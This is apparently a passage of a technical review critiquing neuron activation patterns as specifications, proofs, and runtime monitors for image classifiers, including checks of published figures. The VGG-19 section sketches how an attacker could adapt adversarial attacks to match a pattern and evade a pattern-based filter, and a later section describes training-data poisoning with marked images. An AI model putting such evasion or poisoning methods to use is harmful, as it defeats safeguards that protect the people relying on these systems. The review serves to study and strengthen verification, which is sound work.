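The case against small norm balls is strong, but patterns are not necessarily the best replacement, because one can also choose better neighbourhoods. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) deals with changes to visible features of an image, such as its colours, instead of tiny independent changes to each pixel. Such a neighbourhood still starts from a labelled example, and people decide which changes should not matter.

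### Whose definition of the class?

Proving a pattern shows only which class the network assigns to the inputs the pattern covers, and the network may be wrong. Geng and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper, writing that any data covered by a proved pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class".

The circularity is clear in an extreme case, where the condition "the score for 7 is the highest" is treated as a pattern on the last layer. The network classifies every input that satisfies it as a 7, which needs no solver to prove, and the pattern covers every image that the network classifies as a 7. It is perfect in provability and coverage but useless as a specification. A pattern in a hidden layer is less trivial because the implication needs a proof, but a proof and high coverage are still not enough to make a good specification. Gopinath and colleagues accept part of this point.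 They note that the network's own mapping from inputs to outputs is an uninteresting description, and they ask for something more concise.

An engineer chooses a norm ball before running the solver, and a counterexample counts against the network. With patterns, researchers usually respond to a counterexample by fixing the states of more neurons, and Coarsen frees neurons only while the network still passes. Both steps fit the specification to the network, so low coverage might be the only sign of a bad network.

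An engineer also cannot require a new network to satisfy an old network's pattern, because the pattern refers to particular neurons, and the corresponding neurons in the new network may do something different.

How circular a pattern is depends on whether researchers learn it from the network's outputs or from the true labels. Suppose a network classifies every image of a 1 as a 7 and every image of a 7 as a 1. Gopinath and colleagues' decision trees use the network's outputs, so they could produce a pattern for class 7 that images of 1s follow, and a solver could prove it. Geng and colleagues' frequency counts use the true labels, so their pattern for class 1 would come from images of 1s. The attempt to prove it would fail because the network classifies those images as 7s. Using the true labels therefore protects against a network that gets a whole class wrong, but much less against individual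 mistakes.

### Patterns around mistakes

Gopinath and colleagues show how easily their method produces a pattern around a mistake. They took an image of a 1 that the network classifies as a 2, extracted a closed pattern from it and fitted a box of inputs inside the pattern's region. They suggest that developers could draw more images from the box, study why the network misclassifies them and retrain it. This is a sensible use of patterns for debugging, but using the same pattern as a specification would require the network to keep making the mistake.

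The 2023 paper contains a more awkward example, a test image labelled 7 that supposedly follows the verified pattern for 1. As noted earlier, this conflicts with Geng and colleagues' counts for that pattern. Unless the image and the counts come from different networks, the image must follow the coarser pattern at δ = 1.0, as eight images of other digits do. Marabou refuted that pattern by finding inputs that follow it but that the network classifies as other digits, such as 8.

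Geng and colleagues attribute the misclassification to the image's label, which they present as evidence that the data can be imperfect. They show other misclassified images that follow the pattern for the network's wrong answer, and argue that for many of them the network's answer looks more reasonable than the label. Xu (2024), in *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, discusses the same kind of images in more detail. One image labelled 5 is hard for a person to recognise as a 5, and the network's answer of 0 seems fair. But the network also classifies an 8 with a small upper loop and a 9 with a short tail as 0, and Xu says people may still recognise both digits. At least some of these misclassifications therefore seem to be ordinary mistakes by the network.

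If a pattern can overrule the labels, little remains outside the network to check the pattern against. Geng and colleagues suggest that all images of a digit follow the same pattern once noisy images are excluded, but their counts don't support this. At δ = 0.99, more than a fifth of the test set would have to have bad labels to explain all the images that don't follow their own digit's pattern.

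### What else is in the region?

A proof covers every input that follows the pattern, including inputs that look nothing like the class. Xu tested how much of a digit the network needs by adapting delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink a crashing input to a small part that still crashes the program. The adapted method starts from a correctly classified MNIST image and turns groups of pixels black as long as some condition still holds. It then tries smaller groups, and stops when turning any one remaining pixel black would make the condition fail.

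When Xu required only that the class stay the same, most images shrank to a few pixels. A 1 often became a dot in the middle, and a 4 a short dotted line. The network gave its answers for these remnants a probability of only about 11% to 13%, barely above the 10% of a random guess among ten digits. When Xu instead required the image to keep its complete signature, the digits stayed legible. Thick strokes lost some pixels but kept their overall shape. These digits also looked better than images that Xu had reduced to about the same probability without requiring them to keep the signature.

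Xu concludes that activation patterns capture features that matter to people as well as to the network. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the reduced image must keep its complete signature, which is the finest possible pattern. Removing a few pixels can easily switch one of the neurons, so the reduction has to stop while the image still resembles the original. A class pattern leaves many neurons free and has a much larger region. Xu did not run the more relevant experiment, which would remove pixels for as long as the image follows its class pattern at δ = 0.99. Xu also shows selected examples rather than measuring how many of the reduced images people can read.

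Another part of the thesis gives a reason for doubt, though Xu doesn't present it as one. Xu removes all the biases from some networks and shows that multiplying an image by any positive number then leaves the predicted class unchanged. This is because, without biases, every weighted sum is multiplied by that same number, so the order of the scores stays the same. Xu considers this a useful kind of robustness to changes in contrast.

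The neurons' states don't change either. So in a network without biases, if an image is in a pattern's region, a copy at a thousandth of its brightness is too, even when the pattern is a complete signature. A person would see the copy as a black square, but if the pattern implies class 7, the proof guarantees that the network outputs 7. Most networks have biases, so this exact argument doesn't apply to them. But the ten-by-ten MNIST network has a similar problem because, as explained earlier, an image can change in hundreds of ways without affecting any neuron.

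Gopinath and colleagues did look at some new images, drawn from boxes inside their regions, and report that the boxes for a layer pattern capture the same digit written in different ways. This is encouraging, but they chose boxes that contain as many known inputs as possible, so the images come from the part of the region where one would most expect them to look like digits.

### No input should follow two classes' patterns

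Geng and colleagues propose an additional check, which they call non-ambiguity: no input may follow the patterns of two different classes. (The formula in the paper lacks a "not", so as printed it requires every input that follows one class's pattern to follow the other's too.)

If one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, no input can follow both. Otherwise, Marabou searches for one that follows both. At δ = 1.0, Geng and colleagues could construct such an input for every pair of digits. At δ = 0.99, they proved that none exists for any of the 45 pairs. The patterns at 0.99 fix more neurons, so they are harder to satisfy together.

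If both patterns have proofs, non-ambiguity follows. Suppose one pattern is proven to imply that 4 scores strictly higher than every other digit, and another is proven to imply the same for 9. No input can follow both, because its score for 4 would have to be both higher and lower than its score for 9. Checking for non-ambiguity therefore adds information only if at least one of the patterns has no proof. This argument fails for proofs that allow ties, as Prophecy's do.

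A pair of patterns can also be non-ambiguous when neither pattern implies its class. In an appendix, Geng and colleagues use a small network with inputs a and b that learned to output 1 when exactly one of them is large. They take "neuron 0 on" as the pattern for class 1 and "neuron 2 off" as the pattern for class 0. Given the network's weights, neuron 0 is on when a > 6b, and neuron 2 is off when a ≤ b. These conditions can't both hold if a and b are non-negative, so the pair is non-ambiguous. But the input (0.1, 0) follows the pattern for class 1, and the network puts it in class 0. The input (0.1, 0.8) follows the pattern for class 0, and the network puts it in class 1.

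The same thing seems to have happened on MNIST. The pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99 passed the check against all nine other digits, despite the counterexample described earlier, which the network calls a 4. (The paper doesn't specify whether both results concern the same network.)

Non-ambiguity is still useful as a quick test of candidate patterns. It takes at most one query per pair and doesn't involve the network's scores. If a pair fails, at least one of the two patterns is false, so there is no point in trying to prove both.

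### Labels and experts as an outside standard

One reply to the circularity objection is to compare patterns with labels the network has never seen. In Geng and colleagues' counts at δ = 0.99, 99.7% of the test images that follow a digit's pattern have that digit's label. This is evidence that the patterns track the digits and not just the network's behavior.

However, the evidence applies only to images like those in the test set, whereas a proof is useful because it also covers unusual images. For those, we know what the network will answer but have no labels to check the answer against. Together, the evidence and the proof therefore don't guarantee that every image that follows the pattern for 1 really is a 1.

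Experts can judge inputs for which nobody has collected a label, provided that they can understand the region. Gopinath and colleagues took boxes from their ACAS Xu patterns to specialists in collision avoidance, who confirmed several new properties. In one box, the intruder is six to seven miles away, behind the drone and to its left, and flies in nearly the opposite direction. The advisory is "clear of conflict", which makes sense because the two aircraft are mostly moving apart. In another box, the intruder is 499 feet away on the drone's right, and the advisory is a strong left turn, away from the intruder. (The paper prints the limits on the intruder's angle in the wrong order for this box.)

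The experts' approval shows that the advice is sensible, but not that the network always gives it. Gopinath and colleagues drew some of their boxes from high-support patterns that they could not prove within 12 hours, and they don't say whether these two examples are among them. They also describe only properties that the experts accepted. It would help to know how many the experts rejected, since each rejection could have revealed a fault in the network.

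This kind of review is probably the most convincing way to turn a pattern into a specification. The pattern provides a candidate statement about the network, an expert decides whether it ought to be true, and a solver checks whether it is. But this works only where an expert can interpret the region, as with the five physical inputs of ACAS Xu.

### Features that people can name

Feature-guided analysis tries to make patterns in image networks readable. People label a set of images with features they care about, such as whether the centre line of a runway is visible. A decision tree then learns which neuron values indicate each feature. An engineer can write a requirement in ordinary terms, such as "if the centre line is visible, the position error is small". The engineer can then replace the feature with its neuron condition so that a solver can check the rest.

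The results depend heavily on the feature. Formica and colleagues list the rules from the two original case studies, which used TaxiNet (the runway network) and a driving network that detects objects. On test images, the TaxiNet rule for a visible centre line was 93% precise and covered every image that showed one. The rule for an aircraft positioned on the centre line was only 13.5% precise. The TaxiNet rules averaged 77% precision and 62% coverage, and the driving network's rules averaged 74% precision and 32% coverage.

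No solver can prove that a neuron condition means "the centre line is visible", because whether the line is visible depends on the picture and on what people see in it. If the condition is right 93% of the time, even an exact proof about the remaining layers leaves it uncertain whether the network meets the whole requirement.

Formica and colleagues tried to replicate the method but could not use the original material, because the TaxiNet data belong to Boeing and the developers of the driving network had not shared their retrained version. They used MNIST and a set of lymphoma images instead, and precision averaged above 99% for their first network on each dataset. This was much higher than in the original study, but the features were also much easier. For MNIST, they used single digits and groups of digits, such as "line" for 1, 4 and 7. The network had already learned to tell these digits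 apart, so the experiment doesn't test whether it represents a feature that people define independently of the digit labels.

The lymphoma experiment has a more serious problem. The dataset gives a diagnosis for each whole image but not for the small patches the network classifies. Formica and colleagues kept only patches that a published network classified with more than 95% confidence, and they seem to have used its answers as the labels. They then analysed a network of the same design. High precision here may mean little more than that the rules predict the network's own answers.

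They also conclude that the network's reasoning "does not follow human reasoning". They ranked all 375 groups of two to four digits by how many training images the best rule for each group covered. None of the groups they had chosen for visual similarity made the top ten, while "1 and 6" did. But "line" just missed the list, with 93.4% coverage compared with 94.3% for the tenth group. Retraining the same network design changes coverage by far more than this. For "2 and 7", coverage was 75% after one training run and 93% after another. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about how the network reasons.

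*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the low coverage by joining several rules with "or". Rules from the same tree never overlap, so their coverages add up. In the paper's example, one rule covers 72.5% of the images that have a feature, with 98.9% precision, and another covers the remaining 27.5%, with 83.3% precision. Together they cover all of these images, with a combined precision of 94.1%, calculated from the counts given. In the experiments, joining the ten rules with the highest coverage raised test coverage by about 26 percentage points on MNIST and 31 on the lymphoma images, and lowered precision by less than one point.

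If each of the joined rules implies an output property, the combination implies it too, so a solver can check the rules one at a time. But the replication's MNIST rules had 23 conditions on average, so a combination of ten could have more than 200, and few engineers would want to review a definition of "3" that long.

### Comparison with specifications that experts write

The main difference between these kinds of specification is where their standard of correctness comes from:

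| Specification | Source of the standard | What happens if the network fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement written by an expert | the expert's judgement | the expert has to blame the network or revise the requirement |
| Norm ball | the label of one example | the counterexample counts against the network |
| Class pattern from frequency counts | the labels of many examples | researchers usually make the pattern finer |
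| Tree pattern for a predicted class | the network's own answers | researchers make the pattern finer or discard it |
| Rule for a named feature | people's labels for the feature | either the rule or the network may be wrong |

An expert can write a requirement before the network exists and apply it to any number of networks. For ACAS Xu, a requirement combines limits on distances, angles and speeds with an advisory. But experts also make mistakes. Katz and colleagues blamed one property rather than the networks that violated it, and Gopinath and colleagues had to publish corrected definitions of the three properties in their own study.

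Those three properties also show how far a learned pattern can be from what an engineer wants. The best pattern that Gopinath and colleagues found covered all the relevant training inputs for only one of the three. The pattern groups inputs by how the network processes them, while the engineers grouped them by kind of encounter, so there was no reason for the two groupings to coincide.

Other recent methods also extract descriptions from trained networks, but people still have to make the same decision. NEUROLOGIC's rules for Transformers approximate what the network does. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) uses algebra to work out which features each hidden neuron captures, and demonstrates the method on MNIST with software that displays those features. For example, a developer who sees that a neuron responds to a loop in the upper half of the image must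 decide whether that loop should count towards a 9.

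## What are patterns worth on networks too large to verify?

For most image classifiers in practical use, proving that a pattern implies an output is beyond current verifiers. Gopinath and colleagues suggest aiming for a probability in such cases:

Pr( P(F(X)) | σ(X) ) ≥ τ

or in words: among the inputs that follow the pattern σ, at least a share τ have the output property P. This share depends on where the inputs come from, so an estimate from a sample holds only for inputs of the same kind.

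The weaker claim also has fewer uses. Anyone who runs the network on a new image can see which class it outputs, so learning from a pattern that the output has a 99% chance of being 7 adds nothing. Without a proof, a pattern is useful only if it saves computation or predicts something the network doesn't output, such as whether the network's answer is wrong.

### Bounding the exception rate

Take n held-out examples that follow the pattern, meaning examples that nobody used to learn or select it, and let k be the number of exceptions among them. If the true exception rate is p and the examples are independent, the chance of seeing k exceptions or fewer is

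Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. With no exceptions, the sum is just (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, the rule used earlier. With 200 followers, the bound is 1.5% for no exceptions, 2.35% for one and 4.5% for four.

Supporting τ = 0.98 requires at least 149 followers, even with no exceptions. A sample of 5,000 MNIST images contains about 500 of each digit, so a pattern for one digit would have to cover roughly 30% of that digit's images to have 149 followers.

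This calculation is for a single pattern. Someone who checks m patterns on the same examples and keeps the best ones has to replace 5% with 5%/m, which changes the bound from 3/n to ln(20m)/n. For the 44,971 patterns of the ACAS Xu run, the bound would be 13.7/n, so each pattern would need more than four times as many followers for the same guarantee.

Examples are easy to collect when the property concerns the network's own output, because they need no labels. But a thousand video frames of the same runway are far from independent, and ordinary photographs cannot bound the exception rate among images that an attacker has constructed, however many there are.

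### Skipping the later layers

Gopinath and colleagues used unproved patterns to make a network faster. Their program runs the network up to some layer and checks whether the neurons there match a stored pattern. If they match, the program returns the pattern's class immediately. Otherwise, it runs the remaining layers. If the patterns were proved, this shortcut could never change the network's answer.

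They tested it on their MNIST network with eight hidden layers. They trained a decision tree on the 4,608 neurons of the first max-pooling layer (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch). They then checked the resulting patterns on 5,000 validation images and used those with an accuracy above τ as shortcuts. On separate test images, setting τ to 0.98 cut computing time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 0.9943 to 0.9903.

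The loss means 97 errors instead of 57 in 10,000 images. Some loss is unsurprising because the threshold admits patterns that are wrong for up to 2% of their followers, while the network is wrong for only 0.57% of images. The threshold also applies to the observed share, not to a lower bound on the true share. A pattern with ten followers and no exceptions passes, although its true exception rate could be as high as 26%.

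Shortcuts from the second max-pooling layer saved less time and lost less accuracy because fewer layers remained to skip. Gopinath and colleagues left for future work a comparison with other ways of shrinking a network, so it is unclear whether a smaller network would have lost less accuracy for the same time saved.

### Adversarial images on VGG-19

Geng and colleagues tried using patterns to filter out adversarial examples on VGG-19, an ImageNet image classifier. They learned patterns for five classes from the 8,192 neurons in the network's fully connected layers. Each pattern fixes between 691 and 1,978 of these neurons and covers, on average, about 40% of its class's training images.

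They used two standard attacks to generate 100 adversarial examples from each image that the network classified correctly and that followed its class's pattern. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels in many small steps that each make the wrong answer more likely. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a very small change that alters the network's classification. None of the resulting images followed the original class's pattern, so the filter rejected them all.

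But Geng and colleagues designed the attacks only to change the predicted class, not to also match the pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern could add a penalty for each neuron in the wrong state. If z is the neuron's weighted sum, the penalty could be max(0, −z) for a neuron that should be on and max(0, z) for one that should be off. The same attack methods can then pursue both goals at once. Inputs that meet both goals exist for some patterns. On the smaller MNIST network, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but is classified as 4.

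The filter also rejects most genuine images. The starting patterns cover only 29% to 40% of the test images in their classes, so as an alarm against attacks they would raise a false alarm for 60% to 71% of ordinary photographs. (For two of the five classes, the paper lists lower coverage after freeing neurons, which is impossible.)

Geng and colleagues obtained the same perfect result with patterns reduced by OptAdvPrune, but this is weaker evidence. OptAdvPrune keeps the neurons on which its adversarial examples break the starting pattern, so the reduced pattern is bound to reject those examples. The test used the same two attacks as OptAdvPrune, and Geng and colleagues don't specify whether the test examples were new.

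### Rules for errors on CLIP

Gopinath and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when CLIP is wrong. CLIP labelled 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks with 98.12% accuracy, making 97 errors. The researchers combined the 97 mislabelled images with 400 correctly labelled ones and recorded 263,168 activations for each image from one layer in the middle of the image encoder. Prophecy then learned threshold rules from some of these images.

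The best rule for detecting errors has three conditions and caught 21 of the 48 errors in the training data with no false alarms. On the test data, four of the 11 images it flagged were errors, and it missed the other 45 errors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, fell from 61% to 13%.

Even 13% overstates how well the rules work. The published percentages imply a test set of 149 images with 49 errors, so 11 images picked at random would contain 3.6 errors on average. The best rule for correct answers does no better than chance. Of the 103 test images that satisfy it, 69 (67.0%) were correctly labelled, compared with 67.1% of the whole test set. A second experiment, with separate rules for cars and trucks, flagged 12 test images as errors, and again four of them were. On the test images, the rules are indistinguishable from guessing, although Gopinath and colleagues write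 that they show potential.

With so many activations and so few images, overfitting is almost unavoidable. Suppose a neuron's value has nothing to do with whether CLIP is right. The chance that its five highest values in the training set all belong to errors is

(48/348) · (47/347) · (46/346) · (45/345) · (44/344),

or about 1 in 24,000. Among 263,168 neurons, about 11 should therefore single out five errors by luck, and another 11 should do so with their five lowest values. The decision tree searches all the neurons again at every split. More errors to learn from would help, as would selecting a few hundred neurons in advance on other data.

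### Warning of unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor watches a network in use and warns when an answer may be unreliable. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built one from on/off states a year before the paper on property inference. It works as follows:

1. After training, run the network on the training images again. For each class, store the states of one late layer for every correctly classified image.
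2. Enlarge each class's collection by adding all combinations that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
3. In use, look up the states for a new image in the collection for the predicted class, and warn if they are missing.

Each stored combination is a layer pattern that fixes every monitored neuron. Allowing one difference has the same effect as letting each neuron in turn take either value, so ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ becomes ⟨\*, 0, 1⟩, ⟨0, \*, 1⟩ and ⟨0, 0, \*⟩. The program stores these in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure for sets of on/off combinations. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score.

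On MNIST, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For 10,000 images, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Errors caught, of 119 | False alarms, of 9,881 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (69%) | 684 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (37%) | 157 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (16%) | 41 (0.4%) |

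Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last row, where nearly a third of the warnings concern real errors, but at that setting the monitor misses five errors out of six. They also present it as an advantage that a warning always means the training data contained nothing similar, though the network still classified most of the unfamiliar images correctly.

The monitor for German traffic signs covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in a layer. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. With no differences allowed, the monitor flagged 79 images, eight of which the network had misclassified. With three allowed, it flagged 11, of which six were misclassified. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but the 95% confidence interval for six out of 11 is 23% to 83%.

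A monitor can also tolerate a limited number of differences. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that selects the neurons whose weighted sums always have the same sign for a class. A frequency pattern at δ = 1.0 would fix these same neurons. The method sets an upper or lower bound for each neuron, chosen to exclude values seen in wrong predictions, and warns when the number of violated bounds exceeds a limit.

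Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, instead measure a distance to detect objects of a class that the network never learned, such as unfamiliar items in a home where a robot has just started work. They group the neuron values of each class's training images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. For a box with centre c and half-widths r, the distance of a new point p is the largest value of |cᵢ − pᵢ|/rᵢ over all neurons i. If a box has its centre at (2, 5) and half-widths of 1 and 2, the point (3.5, 6) is 1.5 half-widths from the centre along the first neuron and 0.5 along the second, so its distance is 1.5.

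At first, the monitor warns at any distance above 1, that is, whenever the point lies outside every box of the predicted class. After a warning, a person labels the image. The system uses these labels to adjust each class's distance limit, and once it has enough examples of a new class, it retrains the network to recognise that class. This requires someone to be available to label the images, and Lukina and colleagues note that in fields such as medical imaging there may be nobody who can.

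### How do rule-based monitors compare?

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other monitors, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. Two of Prophecy's developers took part in the study. As a monitor, Prophecy trains a decision tree on each monitored layer to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the trees vote on each new input. SelfChecker estimates how each class's neuron values are distributed in each layer, and warns if most of the selected layers indicate a different class from the one predicted. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the inputs or, in the version adapted for images, on an inner layer.

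Prophecy, DeepInfer and SelfChecker all monitored the same CIFAR10 network, which classified 8,045 of 10,000 test images correctly. The published results for Prophecy and DeepInfer appear to have correct warnings and false alarms swapped. False alarms and correct silences should add up to 8,045, because both occur on images the network classified correctly. In each Prophecy and DeepInfer run, correct warnings and correct silences add up to that number instead. SelfChecker's counts are consistent. The table gives the published rates and the rates after undoing the swap.

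| Monitor | Errors caught, published | False alarms, published | Errors caught, corrected | False alarms, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% | 72.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepInfer | 89.5% | 26.6% | 76.3% | 49.0% |
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |

The correction matters little for Prophecy but much more for DeepInfer, which flags almost half of the correct answers. The same mismatch affects both tools' results on 29 small networks for tabular data, so Pinconschi and colleagues' finding that DeepInfer performs best on average is unreliable.

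Prophecy missed most errors at first because the network made few mistakes on its training data, so the trees had few examples of errors to learn from. Balancing right and wrong answers in the training data fixed this but caused many more false alarms. SelfChecker is clearly better on this network, but it needed about 55 minutes of computing, compared with less than three for Prophecy, and used ten times as much memory.

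These rates come from a network that is wrong for about 20% of images. On a more accurate network, the same rates would mean that a smaller share of warnings is correct. If only 1% of answers were wrong, Prophecy's balanced version would catch about 7 errors in 1,000 answers and raise 186 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in 25 would be correct. For SelfChecker, about one warning in six would be correct.

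### Repair and poisoned training data

Repairing a network without retraining it requires knowing what its inner layers should have computed, but the training labels apply only to the output. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses patterns from Prophecy as targets for an inner layer. A pattern learned from correctly classified images provides the target for the layer on images the network gets wrong. The method first identifies weights that are probably responsible for the errors, then adds an unknown correction to each and uses a solver to find small corrections that satisfy the constraints.

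Usman and colleagues report that repairing MNIST and CIFAR10 networks raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data and 10.40 points on adversarial data. The gain in ordinary accuracy was small. An unproved pattern does less harm in repair than in a safety argument, because developers can test the repaired network on new images and discard a repair that doesn't help.

Poisoning is tampering with the training data, typically by adding images with a small mark and a false label. The network then learns to output that label for images with the mark. AntidoteRT, a defence that Gopinath and colleagues describe in their overview of Prophecy's uses, learns patterns from clean and poisoned images and checks new inputs against them. If an input seems to be poisoned, AntidoteRT also uses the patterns to guess the right label. The overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates.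 The defence also needs poisoned examples, so someone must already have noticed the attack or be able to imitate it.

### Smooth activations and attention

"On" and "off" have a precise meaning in a ReLU network because an off neuron outputs exactly zero. Many Transformers use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies a neuron's weighted sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For weighted sums of −1 and −2, ReLU outputs zero, while GELU outputs about −0.16 and −0.05. A GELU neuron with a negative sum therefore still passes on information, and fixing the sign of every sum doesn't make the network linear as it does with ReLU.

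Attention would also keep the network from being linear even if every neuron in the other layers were a ReLU with a fixed state. In an attention layer, each token (a word or an image patch) receives a weighted average of information from the other tokens. The network computes the weights from the input, so the layer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so no connection is ever completely off.

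A sign pattern still defines a set of inputs, and one can still count the examples that follow it. But the proof that closed patterns have convex regions no longer applies, and a complete signature no longer reduces verification to linear programs.

Most replacements use numerical values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors that count a neuron as on when its value exceeds a chosen threshold, such as its average over the training data, and others that record each neuron's smallest and largest values. Prophecy's threshold rules and Lukina and colleagues' distances also work for any activation function. However, the CLIP experiment shows that threshold rules can be easy to extract from a Transformer without being informative.

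### Proofs about circuits

Researchers studying how large models work internally often look for circuits instead of patterns. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on some task when the rest is held at constant values, such as zero. Researchers usually test this agreement on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves it for every input in norm balls around the samples.

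They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks that the two sets of scores never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find a small circuit, they start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, much as Coarsen frees neurons. For comparison, they also run the same search but check only sampled inputs.

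| Network | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

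The sampled search took less than a second on average, but more than half of its circuits fail on some input close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits are only slightly larger. Unproved patterns may fail in the same way. However, this comparison measures the worst case in each region, so a circuit that fails for one unusual input may still agree with the network on nearly all others.

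Circuits are harder to minimise than patterns because adding a component to a circuit can break its agreement with the network, whereas fixing another neuron never invalidates a proved pattern. Hadad and colleagues give an example that combines the components' outputs by "exclusive or", which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the network's output is x₂ and a circuit's three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one component makes it wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop at three components, although one is enough.

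They prove that this cannot happen if the check also covers all the values the removed components can take on those inputs, and if these values can occur in any combination. One pass through the components then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, just as one pass of Coarsen gives a minimal pattern when the solver always returns an answer. Their experiments use small vision networks from the verification literature, so this approach doesn't yet provide guarantees for a model the size of CLIP.
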